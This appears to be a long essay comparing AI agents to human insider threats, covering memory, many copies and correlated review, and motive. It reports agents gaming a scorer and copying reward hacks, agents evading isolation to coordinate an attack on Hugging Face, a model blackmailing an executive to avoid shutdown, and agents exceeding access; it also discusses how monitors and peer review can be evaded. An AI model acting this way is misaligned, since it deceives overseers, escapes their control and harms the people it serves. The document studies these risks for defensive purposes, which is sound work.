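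A tenth is still far more text than anyone could keep in mind word for word. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, or about eight novels. But models don't reliably recall everything in the window. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of between 8,000 and a million tokens. In one test, models had to retrieve a particular item from among eight closely related ones planted in a long text. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 85 out of 100 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but only 50 over the whole range. Its average on the longer texts alone works out at about 45.

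Other models' scores declined less. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score, which combined retrieval with reasoning, code and other abilities, fell by only 8.5% when Huang and colleagues included the longest texts. The average fall was 24%, and the largest was 61%. Many models also lost less on questions about code than on retrieval, so a model's recall of ordinary documents may be a poor predictor of how well it understands a program.

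Models have particular trouble picking out the right document from many similar ones. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash had to identify the documents relevant to a query. Its first choice was right 95% of the time with 500 documents in its context window and 16% of the time with 10,000. An agent searching thousands of near-identical log entries might have the same difficulty.

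Long texts can also lead models to invent more. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on texts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median model's accuracy was 10.4 percentage points lower on the longer texts. Many questions were about things the documents never mentioned, and GLM 4.5 Air made up answers 12% of the time with the longer texts and 3% with the shorter ones. The test included old models such as Llama 3.1, and one model lost no accuracy.

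Newer models probably do better than these, but "perfect recall" is still the wrong description, because recall varies so much with the model, the length of the text and the question. A model's tendency to invent answers also handicaps a secret plan that depends on getting the details right.

### Searching instead of remembering

Agents mostly search the codebase because the whole of it doesn't fit in the context window. An ordinary text search finds every use of a given name in ten million tokens, whatever the size of the window. The agent still has to know what to search for and recognise what matters in the results.

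An agent could also read the whole codebase a piece at a time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading all ten million once would cost about $80. A programmer who read 1,000 lines an hour would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Because each new piece pushes out an earlier one, the agent would finish with notes on most of the code rather than a memory of it. But it could use the notes to find the parts it needed to read again.

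For an insider, being able to read code quickly is nearly as good as remembering it. Few employees have a reason to read code far from their own work, so a weakness that depends on two distant parts of a system can go unnoticed for years. An agent can read both parts in an afternoon. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can take on large, loosely defined problems across several code repositories. That is a vendor's description of its own product, but it is the kind of work that would uncover such a weakness.

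One disadvantage of searching, for a malicious insider, is that it leaves a trace. An engineer who already knows where the salary records are can go straight to them without searching, but an agent that has to look for them leaves a query in the logs. The query may not attract attention, however, because agents search constantly in their legitimate work.

### Notes from earlier sessions

An employee remembers on Monday what they did on Friday, but by default a model doesn't remember its earlier work. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype that records every tool call and result during a run so that it doesn't repeat itself. Ark discards the record when the run ends, and the next run starts with an empty memory.

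Developers can save such records to disk, but saved notes don't work like an employee's experience. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a coding project that lasted for months. Early on, in three sessions in a row, the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed but was not in use, even though the relevant design documents were in its context window each time. Notes can also go out of date without causing an error, and the agent then relies on a description of code that has since changed.

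The problem occurs in other projects too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, cites work showing that coding agents lose track of a project's conventions between sessions and repeat earlier mistakes. Anthropic reports better results with Fable 5, which it says stays focused over millions of tokens and uses its own notes to improve its work.

Poor memory between sessions makes it harder for an insider to carry out a long plan. A human saboteur can remember a plan for years, but a model that starts each session afresh would have to write its plan down or arrive at the same plan again each time. A written plan might be out of date, and a security team might find it.

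### Why official definitions count knowledge

CISA's definition of insider threat covers "special understanding" of an organisation as well as authorised access, and its examples of insiders include people who know a product's secrets, the organisation's prices and costs, or its strengths and weaknesses. Britain's government authority on personnel security widened its definition of an insider in 2023 to include anyone with past or present knowledge of an organisation's resources. Martin and Mercer object that this makes literally everyone an insider.

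Knowledge is worth including for two reasons. Former employees keep what they know even after the organisation cancels their passwords. Knowledge also makes limited access more useful. At the Russian institute that Bunn visited, a thief who knew about the detector that staff switched off on Thursdays could have taken advantage of it without any extra permission. Pistillo and colleagues count special understanding as a form of authorised access because it could help an insider exploit weaknesses in an organisation's systems and procedures.

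The attack on xz Utils shows how much a trusted contributor can do with such knowledge. Volunteers maintain this free compression software, which most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years and gradually took over much of the maintenance. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many of the machines that installed them.

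Jia Tan, the contributor who backdoored xz, needed the authority to publish releases and got it by being trusted. To hide the backdoor, Jia Tan also had to understand how the project assembled its releases, which files other people were unlikely to examine, and how xz interacted with the software that handles remote logins. Some of this knowledge came from working on the project, but anyone who read the code carefully could have learned much of it. The original maintainer had also written on a public mailing list about having little capacity to look after the software.

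A model could have learned what was written down about the project much faster than Jia Tan did. The project is small enough that most of its code would probably fit in a current model's context window. Jia Tan spent the most time gaining trust, which a company may give an agent on its first day by letting it change code. But the agent would not have learned everything that people in the project knew just by reading.

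### What the code doesn't record

A 2025 experiment by METR shows how much this unwritten knowledge can matter. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that 16 programmers chose 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, close to the example above. METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

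The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed they had saved 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the AI lacked the programmers' undocumented knowledge of their projects. One programmer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd backward-compatibility case, which the model had no way to know, and found this kind of background very hard to supply. Another programmer compared the AI to a newcomer who makes changes in the wrong place. The slowdown also seemed larger on tasks that the programmers knew well.

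When programmers worked in less familiar code, the AI could find things they didn't know about. For example, one programmer asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of change, and it found a function written for that purpose. This fits the distinction between looking something up and remembering it, because the function was in the code, while the compatibility problem was something a person remembered. The sample was too small to establish how much each explanation contributed, and the models are now old.

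In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 programmers, including ten from the first. According to METR (2026), tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR also had trouble measuring time when programmers worked on something else while an agent was running.

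Faster work doesn't prove that models acquired the missing knowledge. The agents may have become more reliable, and some programmers said they now chose different kinds of task to suit the AI's strengths. The two experiments support only the narrower conclusion that, in early 2025, a model could read a project and still lack knowledge that an experienced member had.

Lacking the knowledge that experienced staff have limits a malicious agent too, though perhaps not for long. Knowing which alarm everyone ignores, or which manager approves requests without reading them, can help an insider more than knowing the code. An agent can find some of this information in chat messages, emails and old code reviews if it has access to them. Companies also have a good reason to write down what their experienced staff know, because it makes agents more useful, but a misaligned agent could read the same documents.

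### When models write most of the code

In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of commits (recorded sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub at about 4%, and other AI tools added more. If agents write most of a company's code, its staff can no longer assume they know it better than the model does.

The model's advantage would be incomplete. While an agent writes a program, its context window may contain the request, the options it rejected and the reasons for its choice. These are lost when the session ends unless the agent recorded them. In a new session, the model can work out what the code does but may have to guess why it was written that way. A human author might also have forgotten the reasons, but colleagues could at least ask, whereas AI-written code may include lines that neither the staff nor the model can explain.

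The new session can still read the code much faster than an employee can, so the model would usually be better informed. The gap would also widen as agents wrote more of the code, because programmers learn a system partly by building it. The programmers in the 2025 experiment had made an average of 1,500 commits to their projects. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Three quarters said they read every line. Someone who joined after agents had taken over writing the code might read just as carefully but recognise fewer of the mistakes.

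Screen recordings from the experiment show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it giving instructions, waiting and checking the results. Becker and colleagues measured time but not understanding, so any loss of knowledge is an inference from this change. The inference seems reasonable, since people who spend less time exploring a codebase have fewer chances to learn it.

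Martin and Mercer discuss a wider worry called enfeeblement, the loss of abilities that people hand over to machines. They cite a study in which people with high confidence in generative AI tended to show a decline in critical thinking, while those who trusted their own skills did better. This doesn't show that AI caused the decline, because people who think less critically may be more willing to trust it. Martin and Mercer also point out that the worry is ancient, since Socrates feared that books would weaken students' memories.

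Programmers seem to be getting out of the habit of working without AI, whether or not their abilities are declining. One of METR's participants compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If this becomes normal, peer review will protect a company less, even though its records will still show that a second person approved each change. A reviewer who doesn't know the system can check only that a change looks tidy and passes its tests, and won't know to ask why it touches a file unrelated to the task.

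People who know how a system normally behaves also catch problems that reviewers miss. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He knew the system well enough to notice the small difference and was curious enough to investigate it, even though he wasn't reviewing the project's code. A company whose staff no longer know what is normal would be less likely to make a discovery like that, though software that tracks performance could partly make up for the loss.

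### What an employer can take back

An employee who resigns keeps what they have learned. CISA's revised insider threat guide now covers the risk from employees who leave on bad terms, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An employer has more control over a model because it can choose what information to provide in each session, and the model loses the contents of its context window when the session ends.

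A company can also keep copies of a model from sharing what they know. Redwood Research thinks this matters most when security depends on nobody understanding how the whole system fits together. The company can stop a model from gaining that understanding, provided it never needs one agent to work on every part of the system.

These advantages are real but limited while the model still has access to the codebase. An employee's knowledge takes years to build up and can't be removed, whereas a model's session memory is easy to erase but also quick to rebuild. If the next session can read the same ten million tokens for $80, erasing the last session's memory does little to limit what the model can know. Erasure protects the company's secrets only if the company also withdraws the model's permission to read them.

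Saved notes weaken the advantage further. An employer can delete only the notes it finds, and an agent may have written useful information in documents, code comments and messages as well as in its official memory. Programmers can return code to an earlier version with a few commands, but *Always-On Agents* points out that agents' memory systems don't use this ability, even when the agent is working on code that can be restored this way. Replacing the model may not clear the notes either. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) notes that companies sometimes move stored memory when they upgrade, and found no benchmark that tests how this affects an agent's behaviour. A new model could therefore inherit the old one's knowledge of the company.

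Companies also have a reason not to erase much of an agent's memory, because an agent that forgets everything will keep proposing subsystems that already exist. To make an agent work more like an experienced colleague, a company has to give up more of the security advantage of erasing its memory. One reader of *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* suspected that many tasks might require lasting memory, in which case short-lived agents couldn't do most of the valuable work.

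Ending a session also doesn't delete the provider's copy of what was said. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The model can't consult those records in a later session, so they don't add to its knowledge. They are, however, another copy of a company's secrets that could leak, and they may be useful evidence in an investigation.

The advantage largely disappears once someone trains a model on internal data. Pistillo and colleagues note that developers have reportedly used data from the US Department of War to fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular purpose. What the model learns this way is stored in its weights, so it is available, if imperfectly, in every session, and deleting a session does not remove it. The owner can restore the earlier weights, but then loses everything else the training achieved.

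Training on internal data also undermines least privilege. A company can stop an agent from opening a confidential repository, but if the model was trained on that repository, the agent may already know some of its contents. A company that wants to be able to revoke access to sensitive material should therefore keep it out of training and give agents permission to look it up when they need it.

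## Many copies of one model

A company that hires an engineer gets one engineer. A company that adopts a model can run as many copies as it can pay for, each a separate session with the same weights. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). That comes to

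950 agents × 21 hours = 19,950 agent-hours

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so this is roughly ten working years if an agent-hour counts as a human hour. That estimate could be too low because agents are often several times faster than people, or too high because they may repeat each other's searches or wait for a database to respond. A person with ten years could also learn from the first year's results before starting the second, while 950 agents working at once have much less chance to build on each other's work.

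A rich company could also hire 950 people, but they would differ in honesty, interests and temperament. An employer relies on those differences whenever it asks one person to check another's work.

### When the author and the reviewer are alike

Suppose that a share s of workers is untrustworthy, and that a company picks an author and a reviewer at random. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both are untrustworthy is s × s. If they tend to be alike, the chance is higher. The correlation r measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated workers to 1 for identical ones:

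probability that both are untrustworthy = s² + r·s(1 − s)

The table shows the result when 1% of workers are untrustworthy.

| Author and reviewer | r | Chance that both are untrustworthy | Chance that an untrustworthy author gets an untrustworthy reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated people | 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Partly alike | 0.5 | about 0.5% | about 50% |
| Identical copies | 1 | 1% | 100% |

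With identical copies, a second signature, or even a tenth, does not reduce this risk. Among unrelated people, a third signature would cut the risk to one in a million. A second copy can still catch accidental mistakes, because a model doesn't always repeat a mistake when it does the same task again.

If each worker has a 1% chance of being untrustworthy, 1,000 unrelated employees will include about ten who are, and almost certainly at least one. With 1,000 identical copies of a model, there is a 99% chance that none are untrustworthy and a 1% chance that all of them are. An employer of people can therefore learn from occasional minor cases, while an employer of copies may see nothing wrong for years and then have a thousand cases at once.

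Nobody has measured r for trustworthiness in real models. It probably isn't a single number, because a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another.

### One actor or one character

The comparison with a single malicious employee can fail in two ways when a model has many copies. Copies that communicate and divide up the work are more like one actor who can do thousands of tasks at once. If the copies never communicate but respond to the same temptation in the same way, they are more like a workforce in which everyone has the same character. Suppose that 1,000 agents reconcile accounts for different branches of a bank, and each finds that it can make the totals match by inventing an entry. If they all do so, the bank has 1,000 sets of false accounts even though the agents never coordinated, and a copy that reviews the accounts may see nothing wrong.

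In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson describes two ways copies of a model could misbehave together without a shared long-term plan. Bad behaviour could spread from agent to agent, or something in an environment they all use, such as a company's codebase, could trigger it in all of them. Anderson considers these failures less risky than coordinated scheming but thinks AI companies underestimate them. Such failures might occur even if a company has good evidence that its model has no lasting hidden aim.

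Someone else can also use the copies to carry out an attack. Anderson describes how a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Dividing work is meant to hinder a dishonest insider, but it helped these attackers because no copy needed to be untrustworthy.

### How cheating spreads

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran the most detailed experiments on whether copies influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents were instructed not to write code specially to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so an honest agent had to fail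 the test or report it.

In some experiments the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In others, Vaid arranged 256 agents in a network and let each see the work of six neighbours.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
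| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Network with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, although all had the same weights and rules. Identical copies can therefore act differently, partly because models generate text with some randomness. The agents behaved much more alike when they saw the same cheat.

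A single sentence in the instructions could also have a large effect. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a line saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that line, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when Vaid removed it from the team instructions. This is a small example of Anderson's second route, in which a shared environment affects every copy at once.

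These results show imitation rather than plotting. The agents had no secret aim and no need to hide anything from each other. The cheat showed them a method that worked, and the label suggested it was allowed. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made almost no difference, with 53 of 84 agents cheating when they saw it and 54 of 84 when they didn't.

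People also break rules more readily when they see others do so without consequences, and Vaid expected agents to do the same. The experiments had no human participants, so they can't show whether a team of programmers would have copied less.

Other results suggest cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often cheating would start or spread in a company.

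### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, and it started tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and the aim was to find clues at Hugging Face about how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

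The agents organised themselves much as human conspirators might. They specialised, assigned each other tasks, and adopted rules for pausing or vetoing an action. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run an experiment that might help the others, and METR saw no sign that agents were leaving the shared work to their peers. Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much smaller, such as a few agents breaking out separately (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

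METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human. None did, so the protection that organisations get from colleagues' tips failed badly.

The 90% figure doesn't describe copies in general, however. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat, which Anderson suggests made them easier to influence. The 1,200 were a small share of the agents OpenAI had started, though many of the rest may never have come across the board. Some agents also thought they had no way to contact a person. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the tests ran without many of the safeguards in its products. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise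 infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

The agents did not always act together either. According to OpenAI, agents disrupted each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part on ethical grounds, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. METR also found that agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely reasoned about deceiving people. The agents did coordinate for an unauthorised purpose, which is more than Vaid observed, but that purpose was to pass a test. A scheming model would have had a lasting aim and would have tried harder to hide it.

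The agents seem to have shared a purpose largely because they had the same problem. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 in helping their peers, although METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Human colleagues' interests seldom match so closely. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together on shared tasks. Companies want agents to cooperate, so they are unlikely to abandon that training. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute.

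### Would another company's model be more independent?

If copies of one model are poor checks on each other, a company could use another developer's model to check them. Anderson recommends this and says it is currently unusual. Nadella used the Hugging Face attack to argue for using a variety of models, according to Silicon Canals. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the idea, since its cloud service offers more than 11,000 models. Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026) calls two Copilot products "model-diverse by design", but presents this mainly as a way to match cost and ability to each task.

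Using models from different developers helps less if those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice would have produced 33%, but people would probably also agree more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies.

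In forecasting, the similarity looks even greater. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the answers to 568 settled questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. These are old models, and the gap is probably exaggerated because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Models that answered every question with a random number close to 50% would still have highly correlated errors. The human range also comes from a different study.

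Studies of AI reviewers are closer to the problem of a second signature. If every pair in a panel of n reviewers has the same correlation r between their errors, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviewers

Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.4 are worth about 2.1 independent reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found nearly the same result in practice: nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. Adding reviewers hardly helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5 independent ones.

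*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different developers, and 0.40 between those of different Gemini models, so using different developers did not make the errors noticeably less correlated. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.88 independent reviewers. Adding five less accurate, openly available models raised that to 3.83. A weaker model may therefore be a more independent reviewer than another developer's best model, provided it can understand the work.

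These studies measured mistakes, and two models that misjudge the same question would not necessarily cooperate in sabotage. If both overlook the same kind of flaw, one model reviewing the other's work may miss sabotage that uses that flaw. But a hidden aim that arose by accident in one company's training need not exist in another company's model. Vaid's results support this distinction, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test, while OpenAI's models often copied the cheat.

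Even if trustworthiness were as closely correlated as errors, using a second developer's model would still be worthwhile. If r is 0.42 and 1% of workers are untrustworthy, the chance that author and reviewer are both untrustworthy is about 0.43%. That is less than half the risk with identical copies, but still 43 times the risk with unrelated people. Nadella's advice is sound, though a company that follows it shouldn't treat the two models as independent colleagues.

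### Keeping copies apart

An employer can also try to stop copies from influencing each other, and Vaid's experiments suggest this can work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Among agents that had seen no cheat, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, most of the gap disappeared, leaving 39% against 32%. A company may therefore be able to stop a bad habit from spreading by starting new sessions often.

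Warnings from honest agents can also reduce cheating. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Warnings worked much less well once the record had marked a cheat as accepted. In one experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat was marked this way, compared with 20% when it had no label.

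Isolation can fail, as it did at OpenAI. The company had not enabled communication between many of the agents it was training, but they found ways to exchange messages. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents were using, which happened to erase an earlier message board, and within days agents had created another. Even when isolation works, agents that can't share results will repeat each other's work.

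Isolating the copies doesn't make them less alike, either. Redwood Research warns that scheming copies might coordinate through Schelling points, which are choices people converge on without talking because they seem natural. For example, two friends who lose each other at a railway station may both go to the main clock. Copies of a model could be better at this than friends are, since they reason in much the same way. The OpenAI agents relied heavily on messages, so their behaviour isn't evidence that current models can coordinate without them.

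### What one copy reveals

The correlation between workers also determines how much an employer learns from catching one of them. If one worker proves untrustworthy, the chance that another worker is too is

s + r(1 − s)

Suppose 1% of individuals are malicious and one is found to be. The chance that a second is malicious is still 1% for unrelated people, but 100% for identical copies. Evidence that one copy is safe also applies to the rest, so a company can spread the cost of testing across every copy. In *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, a talk to security specialists, Shlegeris (2025) pointed out that an employer couldn't fill half of an employee's working day with tests, but could put a model through the equivalent of thousands of years of them.

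In practice one copy's behaviour is less conclusive, because behaviour depends on the situation. Someone who tested Vaid's agents only when they were alone would have seen 7% cheat and would have had no warning of the 94%. One copy's behaviour is strong evidence about other copies in similar circumstances, but weaker evidence about copies that have read different things or have different teammates.

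The employer also has to recognise that one incident may be a sign of many more. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, along with other cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled an outage in July did not know about the board or realise how much the agents were communicating. A manager might reasonably ignore one employee who left odd notes in a shared folder, but when one copy of a model used a message board, other copies were likely to do the same.

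Acting on the discovery is also more disruptive, because it affects every copy. If copies of one model do all of a bank's accounting, the bank must either stop the work or continue with copies it no longer trusts, and its managers will be tempted to explain the evidence away. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible and delayed training its most advanced models. A company can withdraw a model more easily if it keeps another developer's model ready, even if the two make many of the same mistakes.

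## Motive and deterrence

Speed, broad skills and large numbers increase the harm a model could do to its employer, but they don't give it a motive. Much of what security specialists know about insiders concerns why trusted people turn against their employers and what stops them. This is hard to apply to a model, which has no debts or career and can't be imprisoned.

### Why people turn, and what stops them

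Intelligence services traditionally sort the motives of spies into money, ideology, coercion and ego. Aldrich Ames passed CIA secrets to Moscow for money. Kim Philby spied for the Soviet Union out of communist conviction while rising to head the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6. Insider-threat programmes also look for grievances, such as anger over a bonus, and for changes in private life, such as a divorce or sudden debt.

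Before hiring someone, an employer may look for large debts, criminal associates or suspicious travel. Some also run psychological assessments because, according to Martin and Mercer, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider wrongdoing. These signs are weak evidence, and specialists still struggle to find reliable predictors of who will betray an employer. Organisations can also miss obvious signs. Graves (2026) recounts in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that Ames passed lie-detector tests while living far beyond his apparent means.

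Organisations also try to deter their staff, who risk dismissal, prosecution and a ruined reputation if they steal. These threats work only on people who think about being caught. Most of the bank insiders Randazzo and colleagues studied had not considered the consequences, though the threats may have stopped other employees.

### What a model has instead

Graves argues that models don't betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego. Some human motives still have a loose counterpart in a model, as the table shows.

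| In a person | What an employer can look for | Nearest counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Debts, unexplained wealth | A score or reward that training has taught it to pursue |
| Ideology | Associates, declared loyalties | Values it picked up from training data or from the people who rated its answers |
| Coercion | Debts or secrets that give someone a hold over the person | An outsider's text that steers it |
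| Ego | Narcissism, a need for recognition | No clear counterpart |
| Grievance | Disputes with managers | No clear counterpart, though models have acted the part in staged scenarios |
| Change in private life | Divorce, sudden debt | New data, edited instructions or an update |

The motive that matters most in practice is a model's counterpart to money, which is reward. A thief usually wants money to spend outside work, whereas a model's reward depends on its tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to trick an automated scorer, much like employees who fake their results to meet a target. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, largely because of pressure to meet sales targets. They acted deliberately and did serious harm, but most of them probably had nothing against the bank.

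The comparison holds less well for deterrence. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the AI counterpart of disciplinary sanctions. Switching off a dangerous model removes it, but the prospect of being switched off is a poor deterrent, because a model indifferent to it has no reason to behave better and one that tries to keep running has a reason to resist. Some employees also react badly to the threat of dismissal, but they can find another job, and they risk prison if they retaliate.

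Courts cannot imprison a model, and Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether anyone could hold an AI meaningfully accountable. The threat of prosecution or a bad reputation can still deter the person who deployed the model and the company that built it, which may lose customers. Martin and Mercer also suggest deterring outsiders by persuading them that any attempt to recruit or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public.

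A developer can retrain a model, which no employer can do to a person. Graves reports that when Anthropic tried to train this kind of misbehaviour out of Claude, examples of correct behaviour made no noticeable difference, while teaching the reasons behind good behaviour was far more effective. Such training is closer to changing someone's character than to deterring them.

Warnings can also affect a model. In Vaid's experiments, fewer agents copied a teammate's cheat when they read that an audit had overturned the decision to accept it, but about two thirds still cheated. The agents had no penalty to fear, so they may have taken the warning as information about what the rules allowed.

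### The blackmail experiments

In early 2025, Martin and Mercer doubted that language models could intend to deceive. They argued that models lack consciousness and self-awareness in the human sense, and called them "bullshitters rather than outright liars" because models neither know nor care whether their statements are true.

Martin and Mercer applied this view to an experiment in which a model traded shares on an insider tip and hid the reason from its manager. The model's instructions suggested that management disapproved of insider trading. An employee would infer that they should obey to keep their job, but Martin and Mercer thought this inference was not obvious to a language model, which pursued its stated goal of making money. They also thought that facing decommissioning was unlikely to make a model hostile.

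In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers gave Claude control of an email account at an invented company. Claude found emails showing that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. It threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 leading models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential information.

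The experiment cannot show whether Claude wanted to survive in the way a person does. But Claude connected two facts from separate messages and used them to threaten the one person who could stop the shutdown, which indifference to truth doesn't explain. However, the researchers had invented the company and planted both facts, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office.

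Anthropic later traced the behaviour to Claude's training data, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). If that is right, Claude was imitating a familiar story and had no grievance against Kyle. Graves thinks this makes the problem more serious, because a model may have learned from other stories that nobody has thought to look for.

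The original results are out of date. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the blackmail rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "near zero", and according to Gulf News, the company says its newer models no longer blackmail at all. A developer can therefore remove a specific harmful response once it knows about it.

A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that agents altered records, hid a change to code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person to act for them. These acts are less dramatic than blackmail but probably harder for an employer to notice. The follow-up defines agentic misalignment as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

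### What monitoring finds in ordinary work

By June 2026, Google DeepMind's prototype monitoring system had reviewed about a million real tasks by coding agents. The system examines the record of each task afterwards, sorts anything suspicious by type of threat and passes it to people for review. Shah and Flynn report that most flagged events did not come from adversarial intent, and that they often occurred because an agent misread its task or was too eager to achieve the user's goal. The review helped DeepMind build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark, to catch problems such as accidental data deletion.

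This is good evidence about what usually goes wrong, but "most" could mean 51% or 99%, and the announcement does not give the cause of the rest. The system can also report only what it detects. In an interview for *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (Kahn, 2026), Rohin Shah said an agent could sabotage research by presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws. A monitor that checks for suspicious commands might miss this, and DeepMind's roadmap lists it among the hardest threats to detect.

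Serious misbehaviour was also rare in Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group in 2026. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published findings, reports that the monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. The model did get round restrictions in some responses, but in fewer than 0.01% of them (100 per million), and it was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002% (two per million).

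*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, sorts individual cases into four groups. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier.

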